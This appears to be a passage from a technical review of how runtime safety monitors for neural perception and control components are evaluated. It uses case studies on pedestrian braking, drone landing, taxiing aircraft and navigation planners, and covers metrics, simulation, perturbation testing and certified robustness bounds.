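The simplest case was image classification on CIFAR-10. A small network with 79% test accuracy classified photographs, some of them with altered brightness. One monitor looked for unusual features inside the classifier, and the other looked for unusual features in an auto-encoder, a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitors by the classifier's errors, the auto-encoder monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.184, a Residual Hazard of 0.140 and an Availability Cost of 0.304. The classifier-feature monitor had 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154, which means it caught 23% of errors and rejected 23% of correct images,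 as random alarms would. When they instead used threat labels, which marked every image with altered brightness, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the classifier-feature monitor.

#### Pedestrian braking

The second case used CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drives along a city street, and after a few seconds a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An object detector looks for pedestrians, and the car brakes if a detected pedestrian overlaps a critical region ahead. The monitor raises an alarm, which stops the car, if image contrast falls too low or if a bounding box appears in front of the car without a matching box in the preceding frames.

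The team ran the scene 53 times for 220 frames each. They used twelve kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, most at several strengths. They scored the runs first by detector errors and then by accidents. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a person or reported one who was not there.

| Scored by | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
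| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes about three quarters of the hazard when measured by detector errors, but only half when measured by accidents. The unmonitored car hit the pedestrian in 15% of the runs, or about 8 of 53, and the monitor prevented about 4 of these collisions. The two measures differ even more on the loss of availability, which is only 6.5% by detector errors but 80% by accidents.

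The two figures for availability come from the same alarms. An Availability Cost of 0.065 corresponds to about 14 false-alarm frames in a run of 220, which is a small loss when the evaluator counts frames. In the simulation, however, the first false alarm stops the car and ends the run, so every remaining frame counts as lost. A car that drove on after a false alarm would lose much less, so the 80% is partly a result of how the team defined the fallback. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the safety result look better than a real brake could achieve. The simulation's scoring is still more informative than the frame count, because it includes the fallback and lets a reader see such assumptions.

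#### Drone landing

In the third case, a drone over a city can no longer locate itself and must land. A network labels every pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree, grass and so on. The software then proposes circular landing zones that contain no road or building and ranks them by hazard. Because the network uses a lower-resolution image to save time, the monitor runs it again at full resolution on each proposed zone and rejects the zone if any pixel is labeled road or building. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

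Guerin and colleagues tested the monitor on 420 images: 70 aerial photographs, each in its original form and with five kinds of disturbance applied separately. Safety Gain was 0.805 and Residual Hazard 0.195 when they scored the monitor's decisions on the proposed zones. When they scored the zone the drone finally chose, Safety Gain fell to 0.108 and Residual Hazard rose to 0.212. They left out Availability Cost because the only mission of an emergency landing is to protect people.

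The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 exaggerates the difference because the two rows use different scales. The first row sums to 1.000 and the second to 0.320. The 0.805 appears to be the monitor's recall, the share of unsafe zones it rejected, because it equals the average of the recalls that *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) reports for the same monitor on the same six image sets. Dividing 0.108 by 0.320 gives a comparable figure for the chosen zones. On that basis the drop is still large, since the monitor rejected 81% of unsafe zones but removed only 34% of the hazard of landing.

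False alarms are much of the reason a monitor may not make the whole system safer. A car that brakes unnecessarily usually ends up in a fairly safe state, but a drone that rejects a good landing zone still has to land. It takes the next zone on its list, which may be worse, or opens its parachute where it is, possibly over a busy road. Scoring each zone separately misses this danger, because the safety return then falls only when the monitor accepts an unsafe zone. Risk-coverage curves also miss it, because they count a rejected input only as lost coverage.

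The landing study also tested a stricter version of the monitor, which rejected a zone whenever the network was unsure whether a pixel belonged to a safe or an unsafe class. On undisturbed images, this raised recall from 82% to 90% but raised the false-alarm rate from 10.5% to 18.7%, and the monitor's contribution to safety fell from 0.144 to 0.122. On images with shifted pixels, recall rose from 70% to 81%, while the contribution fell from 0.134 to 0.053. The stricter monitor did better, however, on images with brightness changes. An evaluator who looked only at recall would have chosen the stricter monitor in all these conditions.

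### Recorded data, simulation and real trials

The drone test used photographs to score a final choice of landing zone, but most systems act repeatedly, and each action changes the sensors' next readings. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes offline tests, which run the network alone on fixed data, from online tests, in which the network's outputs control a vehicle and so change its later inputs. Engineers also call these open-loop and closed-loop tests.

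#### Recorded data

Recorded data is inexpensive, plentiful and real. It is the right choice for counting how often a monitor catches errors, comparing many monitors on identical inputs, and finding weak ones early. It can't show whether an alarm would have prevented an accident, because the recorded vehicle never responds to the alarm.

Offline tests, which use recorded data, can also be a poor guide to how a vehicle behaves in motion. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) found only a weak correlation between a driving network's offline prediction errors and its online performance, as an earlier study had. Ferreira and colleagues' survey cites related work in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. A small steering error repeated over many frames can take a car out of its lane, while a large error on a single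 frame may have no effect. Salvi and colleagues describe a tracker that keeps tracking a car through brief gaps in detection. It loses the car only after nine consecutive misses, and they calculate that a crash would take five more misses.

Many evaluations still stop at this stage. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticises recent failure detectors for vision-language models because their developers tested them only on static datasets. In the paper's own simulations, the monitors can trigger braking.

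#### Simulation with the fallback acting

A simulator can run the same scene with and without the monitor, which is the comparison in the formula for Safety Gain. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulated aircraft that used a neural network to steer along the taxiway. On the test data, the aircraft's monitoring system prevented every case in which the network would have taken the aircraft off the runway.

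Simulation can also reveal what replaces the accident that the monitor prevented. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a test of a learned driving system on 150 simulated scenes, with and without an added emergency brake. Without the brake, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With it, those scenes ended as follows:

| Outcome with the emergency brake | Scenes |
|---|---|
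| Still a collision caused by the car | 9 |
| Full score | 9 |
| Another vehicle hit the car from behind | 11 |
| Car left the road or its permitted corridor | 4 |
| Car made too little progress | 2 |

If we count only collisions caused by the car, the brake prevented 26 of 35, or 74%, but only 9 of the 35 scenes ended well. A safety return that gave a rear-end collision the same score as a safe stop would not show this difference. The 11 rear-end collisions might not all happen on a real road, because the simulated drivers behind the car may not react as people do.

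A simulator can also separate the accidents that a monitor failed to prevent from those that nothing could have prevented. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts a missed alarm only if an idealised braking decision would have avoided the collision. When a vehicle ahead braked, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. When something crossed the car's path, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases, about 76%. Its braking caused no new collisions in either set of simulations.

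In the same study, the choice of scenes limits the conclusions. The crossing scenes included 71,497 cases that needed no braking, and the monitor braked in 1.12% of them. The scenes with a braking vehicle ahead included only 18 such cases, and the monitor braked in 4. These 18 cases provide almost no evidence of how often the system would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Measuring Availability Cost requires long stretches of uneventful driving as well as dangerous scenes.

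#### The gap between simulation and reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something observed in simulation and its real counterpart. This gap is a serious problem for perception monitors, because they may respond to image noise, reflections or lighting that the simulator reproduces badly. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that engineers judged a simulator by its purpose, so one adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A monitor that checks distances and speeds is therefore easier to evaluate in simulation than one that reads camera images.

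Mixed set-ups, such as a real vehicle responding to virtual traffic, narrow the gap between simulation and real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two mixed set-ups and real driving, using a small vehicle with a camera and laser scanner, and identified conditions under which failures in one setting did not carry over to another. An evaluator who relies on simulation should therefore repeat some scenes on the real machine, including scenes in which the monitor succeeded.

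#### Trials on the real system

Trials on the real system include the real sensors, brakes, delays and surroundings, but they are slow, and deliberately testing what happens when the monitor misses a hazard would endanger people. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) describes introducing a learned emergency brake in stages. For the first 10 million kilometres, the model ran in shadow mode, recording when it would have braked without controlling the brakes. Experts reviewed every recorded trigger, with an independent second check, and calculated the ratio of correct to false triggers. Later, the team let the model brake and measured how far the fleet drove without an accident.

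Shadow mode can measure how often the system would brake unnecessarily in real traffic, the figure that simulations estimate worst. Reviewing the triggers cannot count misses, because nobody checks the moments when the model did not trigger. Shadow mode also cannot show what the braking would have done. To estimate this, the same team replays recordings of real accidents in a simulator, which follows each recording until the model triggers and then calculates the car's braking. The other vehicles keep to their recorded paths, so the replay can estimate whether the car would still hit what is in front of it, but not how a driver behind would respond.

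Once the brakes are active, the fleet's accident record measures the whole system, including the behaviour of its drivers. But each situation on the road happens only once, so evaluators can't observe it both with and without the monitor. They have to compare fleets or periods instead, and differences in routes, weather or drivers can be mistaken for an effect of the monitor.

### The choices behind the numbers

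The framework depends on returns that evaluators must choose, and the choice takes a lot of judgement. Calculating the full returns would require knowing everything that will happen after a prediction, which is impossible for a car in traffic, so evaluators use approximations such as "0 for a missed error". In the landing study, the hazard scores rank trees as more dangerous than visible people, because the drone descends by parachute and a tree may hide anything beneath it. Another safety team could reasonably reverse that order, and the same monitor would then get a different Safety Gain.

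The test data must also represent the ODD, both in what the situations contain and in how often each occurs. In the braking experiment, a pedestrian stepped out in every run, usually in front of a disturbed camera, so the 0.075 and 0.800 do not estimate accidents or lost driving time on a real street. As with accuracy results, a developer who retrains the component needs new figures.

Residual Hazard compares the monitored system with one that has perfect perception, and the framework assumes that such a system would always act safely. If the planner makes mistakes even with perfect perception, accidents can still happen when Residual Hazard is zero. The framework also doesn't specify how much availability is worth giving up for more safety. In the runway results, using all three monitors instead of the internal-feature monitor alone adds 0.057 to Safety Gain and 0.245 to Availability Cost,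 and an airline would need some other basis for deciding whether to accept that.

Guerin and colleagues respond to the criticism that these choices are arbitrary by arguing that every evaluation of a monitor already makes them, and that researchers rarely state them. Using recall means treating all errors as equally harmful, which amounts to choosing the simple safety return from the worked example. Using threat labels means treating only unusual images as dangerous. Writing down the returns lets a safety engineer check them against the system's hazard analysis.

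The reply is good, but a stated assumption can still be wrong, and a developer could choose returns that make a monitor look better than it is. Reporting results under more than one set of returns partly guards against this. If a monitor does well when scored by component errors but poorly when scored by accidents, as in the braking test, the accident result should carry more weight, provided the simulated fallback behaves like the real one.

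## Does the monitor still work when its inputs are disturbed?

Fog, sensor noise or a slippery road can make the component fail, and a good monitor then raises an alarm. The same disturbance can also mislead the monitor, which often reads the same sensors as the component. Papers on robustness often merge these two effects, although a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. A monitor that raises an alarm on every foggy frame catches every failure that fog causes, but it also raises a false alarm on every foggy frame that the component handles correctly.

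Sorting the disturbed frames into four cells separates the two effects. The table shows these cells for Dario and colleagues' input monitor under their lightest noise, with their percentages converted to counts per 1,000 runway images.

| | Runway detector fails | Runway detector copes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 319 correct alarms | 679 false alarms |
| No alarm | 1 miss | 1 correct silence |

On 679 images, the monitor discarded a correct runway position that the aircraft could have used. The internal-feature monitor in the same experiment instead missed errors that the corruption caused.

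### Testing with a fixed threshold

The perturbations should come from the system's hazard analysis. For a car, they might include natural changes such as fog and low sun, sensor faults such as noise and delayed readings, and physical changes such as lower road friction or a heavier load. Each severity level should correspond to a condition that can occur on the road. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a driving model with two levels of simulated fog, equivalent to visibilities of about 500 and 100 metres. They also dimmed the images to 40% of their brightness to imitate a tunnel entrance or dusk, and brightened them to 160% to imitate sun glare.

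The evaluator then raises the severity step by step and gives every monitor the same disturbed copies. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a benchmark of models that check whether a driver's eyes are open, used 21 disturbed conditions: three levels of noise with five fixed random patterns each, three brightness changes and three lengths of motion blur. Repeating the noise with several patterns shows whether a result depends on one particular pattern.

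The alarm threshold has to stay where the developer set it before the test. If the evaluator retunes it for each level of fog, the results describe a monitor that can measure the fog and has labelled failures from that level. AUROC also hides problems with a fixed threshold, because it depends only on how the scores rank the frames. If noise raises every monitor score by 0.3, AUROC stays the same, but many correct frames now lie above the threshold and trigger false alarms. *SIFT* (2026) similarly proves that, for detectors that judge a language model's written reasoning, a high AUROC does not limit how often harmless changes flip the verdict. Evaluators therefore have to count the flips directly.

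At each severity, the evaluator records the component's error rate and the monitor's misses and false alarms. Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results show why all three are necessary. Their driving model, Alpamayo R1, plans a path and writes a short explanation of it, such as that the car ahead is braking. They ran the model on 1,996 driving clips with and without disturbance and treated any change in the explanation as an alarm. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the other three.

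| Noise level | Planned path shifts by more than 5 m | Shifts caught | False-alarm rate | Precision | Uncaught shifts, share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (typical sensor noise) | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 82% | 4% |
| 70 (severe) | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 85% | 26% |

Precision rises with the failure rate, so it improves slightly here even though the monitor gets worse at both of its tasks. Uncaught shifts rise from 4% to 26% of all clips because the component fails more often and the monitor catches a smaller share of those failures.

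This alarm cannot run in a car because it compares each explanation with the one for an undisturbed copy of the same images. The paper also counts fairly small shifts in the path as failures. By the paper's formula, the 5-metre threshold combines the distances at all 64 points of the path, which is equivalent to moving every point by about 0.6 m. Measured against the recorded drive, the model's average error rose only from 2.00 m on clean images to 2.30 m under the most severe noise, so many of the shifted paths may have been no worse than the originals.

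Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the average error and suggest it as a formula for assessing risk. The line rises by about 0.05 m for every 10 units of noise. But it is fitted to four noise levels, and the error grows by 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.14 m from each level to the next. An evaluator who extended the line to stronger noise could therefore underestimate the error.

An average across conditions can hide poor performance in one of them. A monitor with 99% recall in nine conditions and 9% in a tenth has an average recall of 90%. If the tenth condition is low sun, the monitor is nearly useless every clear evening. *Beyond aggregate scores* addresses this with a safety gate, a minimum requirement that good results elsewhere cannot offset. A report on a monitor should give the result for its worst condition next to the mean. It should also include results for some combinations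 of disturbances, because real faults often occur together.

### The Dual Stress study

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed-threshold test of this kind on a navigation monitor. The monitored planner steers a simulated one-tenth-scale car past six crossing cars. It is a conventional optimiser, not a neural network, and it receives the other cars' positions directly instead of finding them in camera images.

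#### Two alarm channels

Every 0.05 seconds, the planner chooses the plan for the next 1.1 seconds with the lowest total penalty. Leaving the lane and departing from the desired speed both add to the penalty. For each obstacle, the planner computes h, the squared distance to the obstacle minus 0.6², with distances in metres. h may shrink by at most 35% in one step, and a plan that breaks this limit incurs a large penalty.

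Solving this problem also yields a number for each obstacle and step, the multiplier λ, which measures how much cheaper the plan would become if the rule were slightly looser. A large λ means that the planner is giving up a lot to stay safe. The paper explains this with a car driving straight at an obstacle, for which the highest safe acceleration is

a_safe = (2 / Δt²) × (γ × spare gap − speed × Δt)

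Here Δt is 0.05 seconds, γ is 0.35, and the spare gap is the distance beyond the required minimum. If the spare gap is 0.42 m and the car is set to hold its speed at 2 m/s, a_safe is +37.6 m/s², so the rule does not restrict the car and λ is 0. At 3 m/s with the same spare gap, a_safe is −2.4 m/s², so the car has to brake and λ is 2.4.

The stress alarm adds up the multipliers over all obstacles i and planned steps k:

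S = sum of 0.95^k × λ(i, k) × Δb

The factor 0.95^k gives later steps less weight, and Δb is a fixed amount by which the rule is loosened. The monitor subtracts from S its median over the first ten steps of the run and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The planner already computes the multipliers, so the signal needs no extra optimisation. But when the optimiser finds no valid plan, there are no multipliers and the monitor keeps its last value.

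The other channel uses geometry and assumes that every car keeps its speed and direction. It has fifteen detectors. Twelve check the predicted clearance over six look-ahead times, with two detectors for each time: one fires after a single step above the threshold, the other after six in a row. The other three check how fast the predicted clearance changes, the time to collision, and the deceleration that would avoid a crash. The channel raises an alarm if any of the fifteen does.

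The team set all sixteen thresholds on 500 training scenarios, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones, and then ran 2,000 new scenarios. It scored the alarms with four definitions:

- The brake threat number is the deceleration needed to avoid contact divided by the most the brakes can deliver. Above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.
- The deadline is the last step before this number passes 1.
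- A brakeable collision is one in which the number passes 1 only after the first step, so that a warning could have helped.
- An actionable alarm comes at least 0.1 seconds before the deadline.

Of the 2,000 scenarios, 316 ended in a collision, and 309 of these were brakeable. The stress alarm alone was actionable in 85 of the brakeable collisions, the geometric alarm alone in 18, both in 128 and neither in 78. In total, the stress alarm was actionable in 69% of brakeable collisions and the geometric alarm in 47%. At least one was actionable in 75%, but nobody has tuned the combined monitor to the 10% limit on false alarms, so it may exceed that limit. In the 78 collisions without an actionable alarm, the earlier of the two alarms typically came 0.05 seconds after the deadline.

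#### Eleven perturbations

Chahine and colleagues repeated all 2,000 scenarios under each of eleven perturbations without retuning any thresholds. Five perturbations changed the measurements: two delays, random noise, a 5% chance of losing each measurement, and a combination of the longer delay, noise and losses. The other six changed the car's tyre friction, mass or "authority" (the maximum torque of its drive and brakes).

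| Condition | Brakeable collisions | Caught only by the stress alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |
| Delay of 50 ms | 578 | 147 | 25.4% |
| Delay of 100 ms | 969 | 192 | 19.8% |
| Noise | 289 | 74 | 25.6% |
| Lost measurements | 334 | 88 | 26.3% |
| 100 ms delay, noise and losses | 1,066 | 181 | 17.0% |
| Friction × 0.75 | 402 | 94 | 23.4% |
| Friction × 1.25 | 317 | 85 | 26.8% |
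| Mass × 0.8 | 305 | 84 | 27.5% |
| Mass × 1.2 | 306 | 83 | 27.1% |
| Authority × 0.8 | 346 | 92 | 26.6% |
| Authority × 1.2 | 309 | 85 | 27.5% |

The share stays between 23.4% and 27.5% under every physical change and every mild sensor fault. It falls to 19.8% with the longer delay and to 17.0% with the combination. The team concludes that the signal tolerates errors in the planner's model of the car but is vulnerable to badly corrupted measurements.

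The share leaves out collisions that both channels caught, so it doesn't measure the stress alarm's recall. It could stay the same even if more collisions went undetected by both channels. With the 100 ms delay, the stress alarm alone caught 192 collisions and the geometric alarm alone caught 169. The other 608 had either two actionable alarms or none, and the paper doesn't report how many had none. It also gives no false-alarm rates under perturbation. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that, in each condition, the stress alarm still caught many collisions that the geometric detectors missed.

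The 100 ms delay also more than tripled the number of brakeable collisions, so it must have affected the planner as well as the monitor. To pass, the stress alarm alone had to catch collisions in more than 0.5% of all scenarios, a threshold set before data collection. By that measure the result improved from 4.25% without perturbation to 9.60% with the delay, simply because there were more collisions to catch. The team recognises this and recommends measuring the share of brakeable collisions caught instead.

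The geometric detectors partly made up for the detections that the stress alarm lost. The number of collisions that only the geometric detectors caught rose from 18 (6% of brakeable collisions) without perturbation to 169 (17%) with the longer delay and 308 (29%) with the combination. This favours keeping both channels, although the number of false alarms they would raise together is unknown.

#### Braking at the alarm

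The team also reran the 85 undisturbed scenarios in which only the stress alarm had been actionable, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, or 96.5% (95% confidence interval 90.1% to 98.8%).

A high figure was likely, because these alarms were included only if they came before the calculated deadline for braking. The rerun mainly confirms that the calculation holds for a simulated car with tyre slip and delayed steering. Chahine and colleagues have not yet tested braking at times without an alarm, so they cannot say how much of the benefit comes from the alarm's timing. They have also not examined the three collisions that still happened. A rerun under the 100 ms delay would be more informative about robustness, because the brakes would then respond to a late alarm.

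In six pairs of scripted scenes, another car cut in on the same path, with the neighbouring lane free in one scene and blocked in the other. Stress stayed at zero when the lane was free and rose to about 14 when it was blocked, so the monitor raised an alarm only when the monitored car had no easy escape. In scripted scenes at a junction with a hidden crossing car, the stress alarm came 0.9 seconds before the conflict when the crossing car moved at 1.5 m/s. Above about 2 m/s there was no stress alarm, though the geometric detectors still warned about 4 seconds ahead. The stress signal needs roughly a second of observation to build up.

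These results come from simulation, where scripted cars drove at constant speed and never reacted. The constant speed made the geometric detectors' predictions exactly right, so the stress alarm's advantage may be larger in real traffic, but perception errors could reduce it.

### Proving that a verdict cannot change

A severity sweep tests a limited number of disturbances, and a worse one may lie between them. It can be much worse, since a deliberately crafted change too small for a person to notice can reverse a network's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, points out that the mathematics of worst-case inputs applies even when no one intends harm. A monitor that uses the component's internal features may also be vulnerable to inputs that fool the component. Gasimov's bachelor thesis, *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*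 (2026), found that a traffic-sign monitor detected crafted inputs less well when it used the classifier's features along with the image than when it used the image alone.

Failing to find a harmful input does not prove that none exists, because a proof has to cover every input in a stated range. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences by searching harder than their developers had.

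#### Bounds on activations

The simplest proof tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Imagine a monitor with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, each of which may change by up to 0.1. It has two neurons and one score:

a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

score = a − b

The highest value of a comes from the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. This gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and the opposite choice gives the lowest value, 0.5. Similarly, b lies between 0.5 and 0.9, so the score lies between 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, no permitted change can trigger an alarm. The argument also works for real networks, because the calculated ranges contain every value that can occur, as *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) explains.

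If the threshold is 0.5, the calculation cannot show that the verdict is stable, because the upper bound of 0.6 is above the threshold. But the score can only reach 0.4. The bound is too high because it combines the highest a with the lowest b, and no single pair of inputs produces both. In deep networks, such overestimates can grow from layer to layer. According to *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), these simple bounds fail to certify networks trained in the ordinary way. An uncertified verdict may still be stable, so evaluators should not count it as an error.

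Another method limits how much the score can change when the inputs change. In the example, changing both inputs by up to δ moves the score by at most 3δ. The undisturbed score is 0.1, which is 0.4 below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict cannot change until δ exceeds 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. The bounds on a and b could not prove this. The factor 3 is the Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Thinking* describes networks designed to keep it small, so one ordinary run of the network also gives the safe range.

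The same idea can give a guaranteed minimum AUROC. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses a network whose score changes by no more than its input does. For disturbances of size up to ε, the evaluator lowers the score of every anomaly by ε, raises the score of every normal input by ε, and recalculates AUROC. No disturbance within that limit can push AUROC below the recalculated value.

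#### Activation monitors without nearby false alarms

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, applied bounds to activation monitors. Basic activation monitors, such as Outside-the-Box, raise an alarm when a neuron's value leaves the range recorded in training. A slight change in lighting can push a value just outside that range and cause a false alarm. Cheng's version calculates bounds on the neuron values for all images within a distance Δ of a training image, then widens the recorded ranges to include them. If the monitor raises an alarm, the input is therefore guaranteed to be further than Δ from every training image. Engineers can measure Δ at the pixels or at an earlier layer of the network.

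In a test with a small vehicle on a laboratory track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice at roughly the same rate, but gives no figures.

The guarantee only rules out false alarms near the training data and does not limit misses. Suppose a neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in training and the robust monitor widens that range to 0 to 1.2. An unfamiliar object that produces 1.1 would trigger the basic monitor but not the robust one. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a correct alarm either. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how a single range per neuron can be too permissive even without widening, because it also accepts combinations of values that never occurred together in training.

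The problem can be worse for monitors that record only whether each neuron is on or off, like the original design by Cheng and colleagues. If the bounds allow a neuron to be either on or off, the robust monitor accepts both states. For a training image with ten such neurons, it accepts 1,024 patterns instead of one.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (2024) describes the same drawback for monitors of control signals. Even a fairly large fault in a neural controller can leave its command within the calculated range, so the monitor does not detect it. The method also checks the system's predicted next output to catch some of these faults.

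#### Guarantees against misses

Bounds can also ensure that an alarm stays on when an input is slightly altered. Meinke and colleagues trained a small network to separate familiar from unfamiliar images and used bounds to limit how familiar any slightly altered version of an unfamiliar image could appear. They combined it with an ordinary classifier, which was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.01% for a classifier trained in the usual way.

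When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, the combined system had an AUROC of 0.983 on unaltered images. Its AUROC was guaranteed to stay at or above 0.533 if no pixel in the unfamiliar images changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. The strongest search for harmful changes lowered it to 0.541, so the guarantee was almost as high as it could be. The same search lowered the ordinary classifier's AUROC from 0.938 to 0.003.

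A guaranteed AUROC just above chance is a large improvement on 0.003, but it would not support a safety claim for a vehicle. Meinke and colleagues also found that no method at the time, including theirs, could guarantee a useful false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Their guarantee does not cover altered versions of familiar images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) later extended certified detection to classifiers of any design without retraining them.

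Recent work applies bounds while the system is running. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) computes the set of states a system could be in, given uncertain measurements. The evaluation found no misses in about 700,000 monitored events, but looser bounds caused more false alarms. Cheng's monitor instead accepts more misses to avoid false alarms, because it raises no alarm when the bounds are inconclusive. An evaluator of a "provably robust" monitor therefore has to find out whether the proof rules out misses or false alarms, and then measure the other. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) limits the proof to the region that the system could soon reach. Its monitor repeatedly checks whether a neural network's safety certificate holds there and activates the fallback if it doesn't. The paper demonstrates this on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

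These guarantees apply only within the stated range, which is often tiny compared with natural disturbances. Meinke and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 1% of the brightness range, whereas Priyadershi and Frtunikj dimmed images to 40%, which changes a white pixel by 60%. Bounds on pixel values also don't cover delayed measurements or slippery roads, so an evaluator still has to test those with a severity sweep.

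## Can the monitor recognise conditions in which the AI component is unreliable?

A monitor can flag a single output that looks wrong, such as one lane estimate, or a condition in which outputs are often wrong, such as night rain on a motorway. In night rain, a lane detector may get most frames right and still fail too often for the car to rely on it, so an alarm can be justified even on a correct frame. Conditions also tend to last longer than individual errors, which gives the system a chance to slow down or hand over control before the first bad output.

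The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a monitor of this kind in Tesla cars on public roads. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone and includes software that should detect when glare, dust or similar conditions degrade the cameras' view, and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated version of the software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that NHTSA was examining six more.

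The investigation was still open in July 2026, and NHTSA had not concluded that the software was defective. The crash count also does not give a failure rate, because it leaves out drives through glare or dust that ended safely.

### When a condition counts as unreliable

Let x stand for the features that the system can observe, such as rain intensity, time of day and road type. A condition is unreliable if

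P( failure | x ) > p_max

where p_max is the highest failure probability that the system's hazard analysis allows. A failure can be a wrong output or a breach of a rule for the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane.

The result depends on which features x includes. Suppose a team tests a lane detector on ten-second stretches of driving and sets the limit for failures at 10%. The detector fails on 100 of 1,500 stretches in daytime rain (6.7%) and on 60 of 500 in night rain (12%), so only night rain is unreliable. If the monitor cannot distinguish day from night, its only category is "rain", which passes with 160 failures in 2,000 stretches (8%). Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each has fewer test cases, so the estimates are less certain.

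### Checking for exit from the ODD

The most direct approach is to check whether the system is still inside its ODD. Engineers turn each declared condition into a measurable limit, such as visibility of at least 150 metres, and choose a sensor or data source for it. The monitor compares each reading with its limit and raises an alarm if the reading is outside the limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that act earlier, detecting an approaching limit and restricting the vehicle's functions before normal operation becomes unsafe. For example, a car might slow down when visibility drops to 200 metres instead of waiting for 150.

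This approach needs no data on failures, and anyone can check the rules. However, the boundary only states where the component should work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation, so an ODD will contain untested ones. Separate limits for each condition also miss failures caused by combinations. For example, an ODD may permit both rain and darkness even though the component fails when they occur together.

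An ODD check therefore works best alongside other monitors. Dario and colleagues treat it as one of three complementary types. The other two reject inputs unlike the training data and detect anomalies in the model's internal states or outputs.

### Learning the conditions from simulation

Instead of relying on a declared boundary, a team can run the system in many simulated conditions and learn which ones lead to failure. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, gave an early worked example. Their monitored component was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller steers by this estimate. The monitor had to predict when the system should switch to manual control:

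1. The team wrote a short program that defined ranges for the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. A flight simulator then ran scenes drawn at random from these ranges.
2. In each of 500 runs, software checked whether the aircraft came within 2.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stayed there.
3. The team removed everything that the aircraft could not reliably observe in operation.
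4. They cut the recordings into short windows, so that the monitor would not depend on the starting position or on outdated events.
5. They labelled each window by what happened later. They skipped five time steps, to leave time for the switch, and called the window safe if the rule held in at least eight of the next ten.
6. They trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, and weighted the errors so that it accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Engineers can read the rules of such a tree directly.

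The same observed conditions sometimes lead to failure and sometimes don't, so identical windows can have different labels. A cautious team can label every copy of a window unsafe if any copy is. This amounts to setting p_max to zero and can produce a monitor that raises far too many alarms.

The first TaxiNet monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. In heavy cloud, with no visible shadow, it raised far fewer alarms, but the aircraft still drifted off the centreline near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long strip of black skid marks covered the line. A new version of the monitor also used information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. It switched to manual control on the long strip and back to TaxiNet afterwards.

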